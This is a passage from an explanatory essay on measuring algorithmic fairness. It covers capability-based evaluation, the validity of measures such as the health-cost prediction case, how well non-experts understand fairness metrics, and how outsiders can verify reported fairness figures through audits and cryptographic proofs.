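The second case is predictive text, which suggests the next word as someone types. Predictive text models are often less accurate for African American English than for Standard American English. In 2018, Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues treated accuracy as a resource and applied a version of the difference principle, training a model to do as well as possible for the worst-served group. According to Lundgard, the model became more accurate for African American English and less accurate for Standard American English.

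Speakers of African American English might welcome this, since phones often mark their words as misspelled. Lundgard points out that they might also find it insulting or stereotyping for a phone to imitate a way of speaking that some of them use to resist dominant norms and express solidarity. The experiment couldn't settle the matter, because the researchers tested the model on anonymous online workers whose backgrounds they didn't record and whom they asked to act as speakers of one variety or the other.

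The result therefore supports only the conclusion that equal accuracy doesn't establish equal benefit for both groups. Researchers have to ask the speakers to find out whether they benefit equally. The result is also weak evidence against Rawls's theory, because Rawls put basic liberties and fair opportunity ahead of the difference principle and didn't design any of these principles for messaging apps. Lundgard concludes that the researchers misapplied the theory and leaves open whether the theory is wrong.

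### Five steps and two systems

To build a capability measure for a particular system, Lundgard adapts a process from Colleen Murphy and Paolo Gardoni.

1. Together with the affected people, choose the capabilities that matter for this system.
2. Choose indicators for each capability, such as a number, a rating or written testimony.
3. Convert each indicator to a scale from 0 to 1, unless it makes more sense to leave it in words.
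4. Combine the results, for example by averaging them.
5. Redesign the system until all affected people reach a baseline, then raise the baseline.

Suppose a group of screen-reader users chooses two capabilities for a hiring platform, completing the test and getting help from a person who can offer it in another format. The indicator for completion is the share of invited users who submit the test without reporting difficulties. The indicator for help is the waiting time, scored from 1 for no wait down to 0 for 10 hours or more. Under system X, 90% complete the test and the wait is 6 hours. Under system Y, 60% complete it and the wait is 4 hours. System X therefore scores 0.9 for completion and 0.4 for help, and system Y scores 0.6 for both.

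Neither system is better on both capabilities, so the choice between them depends on how the group combines the scores.

| Method | System X | System Y | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.65 | 0.60 | X |
| Weights of 0.3 for completion and 0.7 for help | 0.55 | 0.60 | Y |
| Lowest score only | 0.40 | 0.60 | Y |

X wins if completing the test has a weight above 0.4, and Y wins if the weight is lower. Sen's idea of agreeing on a range can help. If everyone accepts a weight somewhere between 0.5 and 0.7, they can choose X without settling the exact figure. If their views run from 0.3 to 0.5, some will favor X and others Y, and no calculation will settle that disagreement.

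Completing the test matters to every applicant, but the people who most need help are those who can't complete it, and they wait the longest under system X. Lundgard suggests unweighted averaging as the most basic method because it doesn't favor any single indicator. Using it is still a decision to treat the two capabilities as equally important.

The scales in step 3 contain another decision about weights that is easier to overlook. If the group gives a score of 0 to any wait of 6 hours or more, rather than 10 hours or more, the help score falls to 0 for X and to 0.33 for Y. The plain averages become 0.45 and 0.47, so Y now ranks above X although neither system has changed.

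The baseline in step 5 raises a similar problem. With a baseline of 0.5, both systems pass on their plain averages, but only Y passes if each capability has to reach the baseline separately.

Anyone who knows the scores can therefore pick the weights or scales that produce the winner they want. The weights have to be chosen publicly, with the help of the people affected, and preferably before they see the results. The platform should also publish the separate scores so that people who disagree with the weights can apply their own.

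Choosing indicators needs the same care. If the platform counted only people who submitted the test, those who gave up would disappear from the figures and the completion score would rise. For the text-messaging case, Lundgard suggests using users' ratings of how enjoyable the app is, but these can mislead because people who expect little, like Sen's cheerful man, may be satisfied with a bad system.

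The United Nations Human Development Index shows that a measure with several parts can reach a worldwide audience. Sen helped to design it as an alternative to judging countries by income alone. The 2002 version, which Pogge discusses, averaged scores for life expectancy, education and income with equal weights. In 2010 the UN replaced this average with a geometric mean, the cube root of the three scores' product, which makes it harder for a high score in one area to make up for a low score in another. For two scores, the geometric mean is the square root of their product, which is 0.60 for both X and Y, so the two systems tie.

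Pogge criticizes the index for averaging over people as well as over capabilities. If half of a country's people can expect to live to 30 and the other half to 70, the country gets the same life expectancy score as one where everyone can expect to live to 50. The cheapest way for a government to raise its score is also to help people whose lives are easy to extend and neglect those with expensive needs. A hiring platform could likewise raise its average completion rate by fixing problems for the users who are easiest to serve. Lundgard's requirement that all affected people reach the baseline guards against this, provided the platform checks small groups separately.

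### Predicting cost instead of need

A measure can be readable and open to checking and still measure the wrong thing. Social scientists call a measure valid if it captures the concept it is supposed to capture.

A well-known failure of validity comes from American health care, where hospitals used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted each patient's future health care costs, which its users took as a sign of medical need, as Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) recount in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*. But the health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses. Researchers found in 2019 that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

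Suppose two patients will each cost $10,000 next year. One has three chronic illnesses and sees a doctor whenever she needs to. The other has five and often goes without treatment. A perfect prediction of cost gives them the same score, although the second patient needs more help. An auditor who compared predicted with actual costs in each group would find no errors. The mistake is predicting cost instead of need, and a more accurate model would not fix it.

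The city's benefits system could fail in the same way. Officials may say it detects fraud, but if its training records count every missing form as an irregularity, it partly predicts trouble with paperwork. Residents could confirm that its true positive rates are equal across groups without learning anything about how well it detects fraud.

A measure can be valid but insensitive. The number of tests a platform sends out is a valid measure of how many it sends out, but it is insensitive because it stays the same whether or not people can complete them. It becomes invalid when the platform presents it as a measure of people's opportunity to get a job. So to judge whether a published number is valid, people also need to know what the institution claims it shows.

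*Measurement and Fairness* (2021), by Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach, explains why such mistakes are common. Many of the things institutions want to predict, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending, are not directly observable. People have to infer them from what they can observe, and each inference rests on assumptions. Jacobs and Wallach attribute many of the harms that researchers discuss as unfairness to a mismatch between a concept and how it was measured. Fairness is also unobservable, and its meaning is contested. Two residents who argue over whether to compare precision or false positive rates may disagree about what fairness is, or only about which number captures it. More data could help with the second kind of disagreement but not the first.

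Ragnedda and Ruiu propose that auditors ask who defined the problem, what alternatives those people considered, and why they think the quantity they chose represents the social goal. Hospitals that had to answer such questions could not have treated the choice between cost and need as a minor technical matter. The answers would give outsiders something specific to dispute, but they wouldn't guarantee a valid measure, since officials can give plausible reasons for a bad choice.

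### Fairness scores for generative systems

Validity is harder to achieve for generative AI, which produces text or images instead of a yes or no. A benefits model either flags a claim or doesn't, but two readers may disagree about whether a paragraph is demeaning. The harm or benefit that follows from a piece of text is also often unclear.

*Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025) cites a survey that found 15 distinct fairness measures based on the content these systems generate. Some count how often "engineer" appears with male or female pronouns. Others change "she" to "he" in a request and compare the answers, or search for offensive terms from a list. Different measures of the same bias can give contradictory results, and some widely used sets of test questions contain typing errors or compare groups that are not comparable.

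One of their examples is toxicity, a common measure of how offensive a text is. Research in 2019 found that toxicity measures flagged speech from minority groups twice as often as other content, because they ignored dialect and cultural context. A developer could therefore improve a chatbot's toxicity score by training it to avoid a minority dialect, which would give speakers of that dialect a worse service.

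Truong and colleagues divide measurement into four steps. Researchers decide what they are concerned about in a given context, define it precisely, turn the definition into a procedure for scoring, and apply the procedure to data. They argue that researchers often neglect the precise definition, and they propose building it from three parts. One is the harm or benefit at stake. The others are the factors that should make no difference to it, which they call morally arbitrary, and the factors that can justify a difference, which they call morally decisive. They express fairness as the condition

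F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d)

Here b is the benefit or harm, s and s′ are any two sets of morally arbitrary characteristics, and d is the level of the morally decisive factors. F is the distribution of b, or how often each level of benefit or harm occurs. The condition means that people with the same decisive factors should face the same distribution, whatever their arbitrary characteristics.

Suppose people use a chatbot to write job application letters, and a panel rates the letters from 0 to 10. The applicants are equally qualified, but their names suggest one of two ethnic groups. Every letter for the first group gets a 7. For the second group, half the letters get a 5 and half get a 9. Both groups average 7, so comparing averages would reveal no problem, even though the distributions differ and only people in the second group risk getting a poor letter.

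The condition doesn't determine which factors are decisive. If the developers count an unbroken work history as a qualification, the chatbot may write worse letters for people who took time off because of illness and still satisfy the condition. Truong and colleagues aim to make the assumptions behind each measure explicit, so that experts and affected people can argue about them. They don't try to settle these disagreements themselves. Explicit assumptions make a measure easier to criticize, but that isn't yet evidence that researchers who follow the method produce more valid measures.

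### Cost, power and token participation

Lundgard considers the objection that his five-step process would cost too much. He answers that machine learning is a rich and profitable field that can afford it. He also argues that the social benefits of these systems are unproven and even doubtful, so careful evaluation is necessary anyway, and any adequate evaluation will be expensive.

Lundgard's answer is convincing for a large company that sells hiring software to thousands of employers, but less so for a city's benefits office, which doesn't have a technology company's profits to spend. The office could scale the process to what is at stake, or require its vendor to pay. Lundgard's argument also doesn't depend on his sweeping doubt about the benefits of machine learning. Even if a system helps most people, whoever wants to impose it on the rest should find out what it does to them.

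Other critics think that the capability approach pays too little attention to power. An institution may pressure participants, or it may practice tokenism by inviting a few people for show and then ignoring them. Participants may also have adaptive preferences, meaning they have learned to care less about things they could never have. Screen-reader users who have rarely managed to complete an online test might give completion a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.5. In the example above, this would change the decision from X to Y.

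Lundgard repeats the reply of Ingrid Robeyns, another capability theorist, that the approach is deliberately open-ended so its users can add a theory of power. But they can also follow the process without adding any safeguards. The five steps don't specify who invites the participants, who pays them, who breaks a deadlock, or what happens if the institution rejects their weights.

Lundgard suggests that a participatory and democratic process can itself make a capability measure public. People who spend several weeks choosing indicators will probably understand the result, but if 30 of 2,000 claimants take part, the other 1,970 still see only a published figure. They need to be able to read it, some way to check it, and some assurance that the 30 could have said no to the system. Lundgard allows that participants may conclude that a system should not be built, but his five steps do not oblige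 the institution to accept that conclusion.

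## Legibility: whether people can read the measure

Suppose the city posts this on its website: "False positive rate: 10% in group A, 4.4% in group B." The 1,970 claimants who had no part in choosing this measure may not know what to do with these figures. A fairness measure is legible to a reader who can say what it compares, what a higher or lower value means, whom that value is good or bad for, and what the measure does not show.

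A claimant who can read the city's line knows that it compares how often the system flags people in each group whose claims are in order, that a higher rate is worse, and that honest claimants in group A are flagged more often. She also knows that the line doesn't show how many irregular claims the system misses or how an investigation affects the person investigated.

A statistician may be able to read a measure that a claimant can't, or that a claimant can read only after half an hour of explanation. Anyone who calls a measure legible therefore has to say who can read it and how much help they had.

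### Three neighboring ideas

Transparency means disclosure. If the city posted its code and all 2,000 claim records, it would be very transparent, but few residents could read them. If it instead explained its error rates clearly to a closed committee, the rates would be legible to the members, but the city would have disclosed nothing to the public.

Explainability concerns the reasons for one decision, which don't tell a claimant how the system treats her group.

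A legible fairness measure lets citizens read what officials do. The political scientist James Scott used "legibility" for almost the reverse. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he described how governments use surnames, maps and censuses to make their populations readable to officials. Peru's household targeting system, described in the London School of Economics article *How algorithms shape who the state sees*, is a current example. It uses facts about households to classify their poverty, and these classifications help determine who can get social support.

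### Early tests of comprehension

*Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (Saha, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) reports two online surveys of American adults. Participants read about a hiring manager who had to follow a rule to be fair, then answered nine questions about what the rule implied, such as whether it always let the manager send offers only to the most qualified applicants.

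In the first survey, 147 people read the simplest rule, demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates. On average, they answered 6.2 of the nine questions correctly. But 57 of them said they had relied at least partly on their own ideas of a correct decision. They scored below 5, compared with 7.1 for those who applied only the rule. A resident who sees the word "fair" next to a number may likewise interpret it by her own idea of fairness.

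The second survey randomly assigned 349 people to one of four rules:

- equal selection rates
- equal false positive rates (the share of unqualified candidates who get an offer)
- equal false negative rates (the share of qualified candidates who don't)
- equalized odds, which requires both error rates to be equal.

The average score was 53%, which is modest because seven of the nine original questions had only two possible answers. The researchers had to drop questions that didn't fit with the rest, leaving only four for the false negative rule.

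Scores for the false negative rule were 11 percentage points lower than for equal selection rates, after adjusting for education. Several participants wrote that they didn't understand why a manager would turn down qualified candidates at all. The true positive rate gives the same information, since a system that catches 60% of irregular claims misses 40%. It might be easier to read, but the survey didn't include it. College graduates scored 14 points higher than people who hadn't finished high school. This matters for a benefits office if many of its claimants have little schooling.

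People who understood a rule better tended to like it slightly less. The correlation was −0.11, so understanding accounts for only about 1% of the variation in approval. The pattern was clearer in the first survey, where people who disagreed with the rule scored an average of 7.0 for understanding and people who agreed with it scored 5.5. Saha and colleagues suggest that people who grasp a rule may notice its drawbacks. The surveys can't establish this, but they are a reason not to treat a lack of complaints as informed approval.

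### Finding the worst-off group without understanding the measure

In September 2026, Verheyden and colleagues tested a dashboard called FairAware, which displays fairness measures for software that suggests vacancies to job seekers. They invented 10,000 job seekers and put some groups, such as women and older people, at a disadvantage, so they knew what a careful user should find. For each group, the dashboard showed four measures and an overall fairness score combining them. The participants were 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers.

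When asked to pick a trait and name the group that fared worst, 42 of the 70 participants answered correctly, 14 gave unclear answers (typically "gender" instead of "women"), and 14 were wrong. But the median score on a test of understanding was only 43%, up from 40% before the tasks. People with higher test scores were no better at finding the worst-off group, though people who spent longer on the task were. The dashboard made low scores easy to spot, so users could point to the right group without knowing what the score measured.

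The 43% is not an estimate of how well people understand any one measure, because the researchers built the test themselves, made some questions hard on purpose, and devoted most of the points to the overall score. The answers about the impact ratio are more informative, and show that a multiple-choice quiz can make a measure look more legible than it is. After using the dashboard, 43 people picked the correct meaning of a ratio of 0.75 from a list. Sixteen of them got no credit when they had to explain the impact ratio in their own words, even though they could still see the list.

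Experts can also be confused about whether a high or low value of a measure indicates unfairness. Verheyden and colleagues define the impact ratio so that a low value indicates discrimination, but in their discussion they treat a high value as a sign of unfairness.

Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. Their confidence correlated more strongly with how familiar they already were with fairness measures (0.51) than with their test scores (0.26). So if the city asks residents whether its web page is clear, it will mostly learn how comfortable they feel. It would learn more by asking them to explain the line in their own words.

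### Which measures people choose

Institutions often publish selection rates because they are easy to calculate and the law sometimes refers to them. People often want a different measure when they can choose. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) asked people with no AI training to judge a credit-rating model in individual sessions lasting nearly two hours. Participants chose which applicant characteristics, such as gender or age, the model should be fair about, and picked a fairness measure for each.

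The 26 people whose answers the researchers analyzed made 128 such matches.

| Measure | What it requires | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | Changing this fact about an applicant would not change the prediction | 31 |
| Custom criteria | Whatever the participant specified, usually a combination of existing measures | 28 |
| Equal opportunity | Applicants with good credit have the same chance of a good rating in each group | 20 |
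| Conditional statistical parity | Groups have equal selection rates once relevant facts, such as savings, are the same | 18 |
| Consistency | Similar applicants get the same prediction | 18 |
| Equalized odds | Both kinds of error are equally common in each group | 10 |
| Demographic parity | Groups have equal selection rates | 0 |

These are counts of choices, so someone who applied one measure to six facts counts six times. But 20 of the 26 participants used different measures for different facts. Their concerns also went beyond the traits that discrimination law protects. For instance, 15 people wanted to check whether the model treated applicants with and without a registered telephone differently.

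The study recruited only 30 people, and 29 of them had a university degree. Nine participants said understanding the measures took considerable time and effort. The results show what educated people choose after a long introduction, which may differ from what most claimants would choose.

Preferences may also depend on the decision at stake. Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021), in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, interviewed 12 parents and social workers about software that estimates a child's risk of maltreatment. The participants slightly preferred equalized odds to equal selection rates or to leaving traits such as race out of the model. They seldom agreed on which individual families should receive the same prediction, which is a problem for measures like consistency that require someone to decide who counts as similar.

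In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (February 2026), Luo, Ghanta and colleagues asked 18 people to build their own fairness criteria for a credit model. Participants first described fairness in their own words. They then looked at cards explaining eight existing measures and, with help from software and a researcher, turned their ideas into measures a computer could calculate.

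The participants produced 47 criteria. Fifteen used an existing measure unchanged, 8 combined several, and 6 were new measures of the model's results. The other 18 concerned how the model reaches its decisions, which none of the eight existing measures covered. One participant wanted gender, foreign-worker status and telephone registration kept out of the model's training. Another required the model to consider credit history and savings, give credit history the most weight, and give gender and age no weight.

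Afterwards, participants averaged 89% on a ten-question multiple-choice quiz about fairness concepts. This score isn't directly comparable with the 43% for FairAware, because the tests were different and multiple-choice questions are easier. But it suggests that people without technical training can learn this material with an hour and a half of help.

### When the preferred measure is harder to read

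Anyone can understand the question behind counterfactual fairness, but it is hard to know what the answer leaves out. For example, "Would the bank have decided differently if I were a man?" is about the person asking it, not an average.

Both credit studies used a simple version of the test, which switches one recorded fact and leaves the rest alone. Suppose the city's system never receives the column that records each claimant's group. Switching that column can't change any decision, so the city could truthfully report that 0% of decisions depend on it. The system could still flag 10% of honest claimants in group A and 4.4% in group B, because other facts in the records partly reveal which group a person belongs to. A resident could understand the question and still misread "0%" as "no discrimination".

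A fuller version of the test would also change whatever else would have been different in the claimant's life. This version is closer to what many people mean by the question, but few residents could follow the assumptions behind the result.

Rules about how the model works raise a similar problem. "Gender has no weight" has a clear meaning in a simple model that adds up weighted facts, like the one in the February study. More complex models have no single weight for gender, so someone would have to estimate how much gender affects the prediction and explain the estimate. Combined criteria have more parts to follow. One participant required both that switching an applicant's gender never change the prediction and that men and women receive good ratings equally often. If the bank reported only that its model had failed, a reader wouldn't know which requirement it had missed.

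Selection rates are easier to read and usually easier for outsiders to check, yet none of the 26 people in the credit study chose equal selection rates. A good compromise is to publish a few simple group figures and, beside them, the measures that affected people chose, each with a sentence on what it can miss. This is better than publishing dozens of custom figures that hardly anyone would read, or only the institution's favorite measure, with the excuse that the public wouldn't understand any other. The group figures would also help people interpret the chosen measures. In the example above, a resident who saw 10% and 4.4% next to the 0% would have a reason to ask how both could be true.

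### A formula, a percentage and a count

The city could write its line in at least three ways.

| Form | The city's line |
|---|---|
| Formula | P(D = 1 given Y = 0, G = A) = 0.10; P(D = 1 given Y = 0, G = B) = 0.044 |
| Percentage | The false positive rate is 10% in group A and 4.4% in group B. |
| Counts of people | Out of every 1,000 people in group A whose claims are in order, the system flags 100 for investigation. In group B, it flags 44 out of every 1,000. |

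The formula is exact, but readers need to know the notation to understand it. Readers of the percentage, which is shorter, have to work out what the 10% is a share of. The counts include this information, so readers are less likely to confuse the share of honest claimants whom the system flags with the share of flagged claimants who are honest. The counts also use the same total for both groups, which makes them easier to compare at a glance than the actual numbers, 80 out of 800 and 40 out of 900.

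The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that doctors and patients reason better about medical tests when they see counts of people instead of conditional percentages. A false positive in a benefits system has the same structure as one in a medical test, so the advice probably carries over. But neither Saha's surveys nor the FairAware study compared counts with percentages, so the city should test both with some claimants before choosing.

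Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues (2023), in *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?*, had more than 1,300 people choose repeatedly between two investment models. One gave men and women the same return, while the other had a higher average return but favored one gender. For example, the fair model might return 50% to everyone and the biased one 40% to men and 80% to women. People chose the fair model more often when they read the returns as text than when they saw them in a bar chart. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that written numbers make the difference easier to work out, while a chart draws attention to the tallest bar.

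Choosing the fairer model is an imperfect test of understanding the figures, since someone can notice a gap and not care about it. A more worrying result for legibility is that people tended to avoid a model the researchers had labeled as biased, even if it was actually the fairer of the two. So if a city puts a word like "biased" or "fair" next to its figures, the word may influence residents more than the figures do.

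The city also has to decide how much context to provide. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people to rate models that detect cancer in patients of two races. When participants had no information about each race separately, they preferred models that were equally accurate for both. When they learned that a model trained only on one race was, say, 88% accurate and a model trained only on the other was 78% accurate, they often considered it fairer to keep that difference. They did so even though one alternative was 88% accuracy for everyone, which would have helped one race without harming the other. Perhaps some participants were judging what was realistic. The researchers recruited through computer science and data science channels, so the participants don't represent the general public, but the result suggests that background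 information can change how people judge the same accuracy figures. If the city explains its 10% and 4.4% by the different base rates, it should also say that a difference in base rates doesn't show that the gap is justified.

### The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit

Before people can read a fairness measure, they have to know there is a system to measure. A 2017 Seattle law required the city to list its surveillance technologies and report on their effects. Researchers later found that the staff who carried out the law didn't regard any of the listed technologies as algorithmic, although several used machine learning. Katell, Dailey and colleagues call this a "crisis of legibility" in *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* (2019).

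Their toolkit, which they designed with a civil rights organization and other community groups, has three parts. A flowchart helps people work out whether a technology contains an algorithm and what the algorithm does. A license plate reader, for instance, may look like just a camera, but it also reads plate numbers and checks them against a list of wanted plates. If it ignores which state issued a plate, it can mistake a driver from Arizona for one from Pennsylvania. A questionnaire suggests what to ask officials about errors and about the harm a system could do even when it works correctly. An online demonstration shows how facial recognition can perform differently for people with lighter and darker skin.

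The community groups changed the toolkit considerably. The researchers first designed it for policymakers, but in June 2019 their partners persuaded them to make it for community organizers instead. In July, participants asked for less technical language, and the researchers shifted from machine learning concepts to practical questions, such as whether operators learn how accurate the system is. In August, panels of people from communities harmed by such technologies pointed out further barriers, and the researchers shortened the toolkit. The project's data science advisers had wanted fuller descriptions of the algorithms, but these descriptions easily overwhelmed the community members.

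The toolkit does more to make systems legible than to make fairness measures legible. Katell and colleagues also describe how they designed it but don't test whether people understand systems better after using it. Still, an organizer reading the city's line could use the toolkit's questionnaire to ask what "positive" means, how the city estimated the number of honest claimants, and what happens to people after the system flags them.

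### One score or a table

The city might decide that even two percentages are too much and publish a single fairness score. For each of the four measures in the benefits example, it could divide the lower of the two groups' values by the higher. This gives 0.50 for selection rates, 0.44 for false positive rates, and 1 for both true positive rates and precision. The average is 0.74, so the city could announce that its system is "74% fair".

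This score is shorter than a table but harder to read. A resident can tell that higher is better, but not what the score compares or which group is worse off. A system with a ratio of 0.74 on every measure would get the same score, although it would treat people quite differently. The score also depends on weights that the reader can't see. Doubling the weight on true positive rates and precision raises it to 82%, and doubling the weight on the other two measures lowers it to 65%.

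Readers may also take a score like this literally. While Verheyden and colleagues were designing FairAware, one of their five testers wondered whether an overall score of 77% meant that 77 out of 100 people were treated fairly. The score was actually a weighted combination of four measures.

A single score can still be useful. FairAware calculated one for each group, which quickly showed users where to look. A long table can also be illegible, especially if higher is better for some measures and lower is better for others. One tester worried that people might not click through to the four measures if the dashboard initially showed only the overall score. The city could avoid these problems by printing a short table with any overall score below it, and by saying in words which group each figure favors.

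### Measures that only advocates can read

Many claimants will never look at the city's website, however well it presents the figures. A welfare rights group could read the figures for them. If the advocates notice that the system wrongly flags group A more than twice as often as group B, they can complain to the city, and every claimant in group A may benefit.

But advocates can misread a measure too. In the FairAware study, the human resources employees understood the measures no better than the job seekers did, and familiarity with fairness measures raised people's confidence more than their scores. Advocates may also have different priorities from the people they represent. An organization that campaigns against discrimination might focus on the gap between groups A and B, while claimants in both groups might care more about how long an investigation delays their money. If claimants can't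 read the measure at all, they won't notice that it leaves out the delay, and they can't tell their advocates to ask for something else.

As with expert auditors, the members can leave the checking to their advocates, but they need to understand any standard the advocates accept for them. An advocate could explain the measure at a meeting and then ask a few members to say in their own words what it compares, whether a higher or lower value is worse, who bears the risk and what is missing. If the members can't, the advocates should find a better explanation or ask the city for a simpler measure before agreeing to anything.

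## Verifiability: whether outsiders can check the measure

A claimant may understand the city's false positive rate perfectly and still have only the city's word for it. A fairness measure is verifiable if people other than the institution can check that the reported value is true of the system in use. When the city reports that it wrongly flags 10% of honest claimants in group A, it makes six claims that someone outside would have to check:

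1. The 1,000 people it counted are all the claimants in group A, or a fair sample of them.
2. They really belong to group A.
3. The 800 claims that it counts as in order really are in order.
4. One particular model, which the city can identify, produced the flags.
5. The model flagged 80 of the 800 claims, and 80 ÷ 800 is 10%.
6. The city uses the same model to choose whom to investigate now.

One false statement is enough to make the figure misleading. Suppose 40 of the 80 people whom the system wrongly flagged found the investigation too burdensome and withdrew their claims, and the city counts only completed claims. It would then report 40 ÷ 760, or 5.3%. An outsider who only repeated the division would find nothing wrong.

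### What each measure requires

Some measures depend on fewer of these claims than others.

| Measure | People's groups | True outcomes | Running the model again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, impact ratio | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Precision | Needed | For flagged people | Not needed |
| True and false positive rates | Needed | For flagged people and at least a random sample of the others | Not needed |
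| Counterfactual fairness (simple version) | Needed | Not needed | Needed |

The last column applies to past decisions. Anyone using last year's rates to estimate next year's also has to know that the city hasn't changed the model.

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows that an auditor can calculate most group measures from simple shares of the population. To compare selection rates in two groups, she needs four shares. Group A makes up 50% of the city's claimants, and 10% of all claimants are flagged members of group A. For group B, the shares are 50% and 5%. Dividing each group's flagged share by its share of claimants gives selection rates of 20% for group A and 10% for group B. Comparing both error rates takes eight shares, and she can't calculate any of them without knowing whose claims are in order.

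A random sample of unflagged claimants can supply the missing outcomes, but it estimates the false positive rate more precisely than the true positive rate. Suppose the city investigates 200 of the 800 unflagged claimants in group A and finds 20 irregular claims. The 95% confidence interval is then about 50 to 110 irregular claims among the 800. The system caught 120 irregular claims, so its true positive rate could be anywhere from 52% to 71%, depending on how many it missed. The false positive rate would be between 9.6% and 10.4%, because the large majority of unflagged claimants are honest in either case.

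A bank can't find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan without lending her the money, and an employer can't find out how well a rejected applicant would have worked without hiring him. Outsiders can still check these institutions' selection rates.

Investigations can miss irregularities. If investigators search group A's papers more thoroughly than group B's, they will miss more in group B, and its claims will look more honest than they are. To test for this, the city could ask a second investigator, who doesn't know the claimants' groups, to re-examine a random sample of files.

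### Finding out who belongs to which group

If an institution never asks about ethnicity or disability, neither it nor an auditor who has only its records can compare its decisions across those groups. The simplest remedy is to ask people. This lets them describe themselves, but some will decline, especially if they fear the answer will count against them. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 people in group A don't answer, and the system flagged 80 of them and 120 of the other 800. Group A's selection rate among those who answered would be 15%, while its true rate is 20%.

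The institution can also estimate people's groups from their names and addresses, as American regulators have done to look for racial discrimination in car loans. Suppose the method misclassifies 15% of the people in each of the city's groups. If its errors are unrelated to whom the system flags, the estimated selection rates will be 18.5% and 11.5%, and the gap will look smaller than it is.

But the mistakes may well be related to the flags. An estimate that uses addresses will tend to misclassify members of group A who live among group B, and a model that uses addresses may treat these people like their neighbors. If the system flags 10% of the misclassified members of group A and 20% of those of group B, the estimated rates will be 21.5% and 8.5%, which makes the gap look larger than it is. An auditor who doesn't know which kind of mistake is more common can't correct for this. Estimation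 also creates a file of guesses about people's ethnicity, which they never agreed to and may never see.

Another option, proposed by Michael Veale and Reuben Binns, is to let a separate organization hold the sensitive data. Toreini, Mehrnezhad and Van Moorsel (2023) object in *Verifiable Fairness* that the organization would see sensitive data, decisions and perhaps the model's inner workings, and that everyone would have to trust it not to misuse them.

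Cryptographers can reduce this risk by splitting the data. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) summarizes a design by Niki Kilbertus and colleagues in which each person divides the sensitive fact between the company and a regulator. For example, the person could toss a coin, tell only the regulator how it landed, and give the company the true answer after heads or the opposite answer after tails. Neither organization alone can tell which group the person belongs to, but they can calculate group totals together using further cryptography. People still have to answer truthfully, and the two organizations must not pool what they know.

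### How many people a check needs

Outsiders with the complete records can calculate last year's rates exactly, such as 20% for one group and 10% for another, however small the groups are. They need statistical inference if they see only a sample of the decisions, or if they want to know whether a gap comes from the system or from chance differences between the people who applied.

Suppose an auditor wants to detect a gap at the four-fifths line, such as selection rates of 20% and 16%. She accepts a 5% risk of reporting a gap when the true rates are equal, and she wants an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size if it exists. The number of people she needs in each group is

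n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.16 × 0.84) ÷ (0.20 − 0.16)² ≈ 1,440

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The middle bracket reflects how much the two rates vary from sample to sample. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people needed. Detecting a gap as wide as the city's, 20% against 10%, takes about 200 people per group, while telling 20% from 18% takes about 6,000.

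Even with 1,440 people per group, the auditor could show only that the rates differ. If she found rates of exactly 20% and 16%, the 95% confidence interval for the impact ratio would run from about 0.68 to 0.94, so she couldn't say whether the true ratio was above or below 0.8.

Many groups are much smaller than this. With 100 people in each group, she would have only about an 11% chance of detecting the gap between 20% and 16%. More data on the larger group would help only up to a point. Even if she knew that group's rate exactly, she would need about 660 people in the smaller one. A finding of "no significant difference" for a small group is therefore very weak evidence that the system treats that group fairly.

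Groups shrink quickly when an auditor combines traits, as New York City's rules for hiring software require. If an employer has 10,000 applicants of two sexes and seven ethnic groups, an ethnic group that makes up 2% of them may include only about 100 women. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If the auditor made 13 independent comparisons and all the true rates were equal, she would find at least one "significant" gap about half of the time. She could use a stricter test, but she would need larger groups. It may be better to pool decisions from several years, or from several employers that use the same software, as long as the model stayed the same.

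Checking error rates requires an even larger sample, because each rate is calculated from only some of the people in it. To tell a true positive rate of 60% from one of 50%, the auditor needs about 380 irregular claims in each group. If 10% of a group's claims are irregular, someone would have to investigate about 3,800 randomly chosen claims from that group to find 380.

The model's owner can do much of the work of evaluating cases for the auditor. Couteau and colleagues analyze audits in which the auditor doesn't trust the owner. In the simplest version, the auditor sends the owner a random sample of cases, the owner reports the result for each one, and the auditor checks some of the reports herself. If 4% of the reports are wrong, checking 75 at random will turn up at least one error about 95% of the time.

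Let g be the difference between the largest error the auditor is willing to accept and the smallest one she has to catch. The sample has to grow in proportion to 1/g², but the number of cases she checks herself grows only in proportion to 1/g. Halving g therefore quadruples the sample but only doubles her checks. Couteau and colleagues also prove that, unless the rates are close to 0% or 100%, no exchange with the owner reduces the number of new people she has to draw from a real population.

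### Open records, auditors and proofs

Outsiders can check a measure in three main ways, which differ in what stays secret and whom the public has to trust.

| Way of checking | Who can check | What stays secret | What the public takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open data and code | Anyone with the skill | Nothing | That the records are accurate and the institution uses the published model |
| Auditor with privileged access | The auditor | Data and model | The auditor's competence and independence |
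| Cryptographic proof | In some designs, anyone with a computer | Data and model | That the data in the proof are accurate and relevant |

With open data and code, a critic can recalculate the city's figures, try other measures and look for groups that the city never considered. But benefit claims contain facts about income, health and family, and removing the names is often not enough, because neighbors may recognize the only widow on their street with five children. The city could publish the model without the claims, and outsiders could then test how it treats invented claimants. They would not learn how often such people apply.

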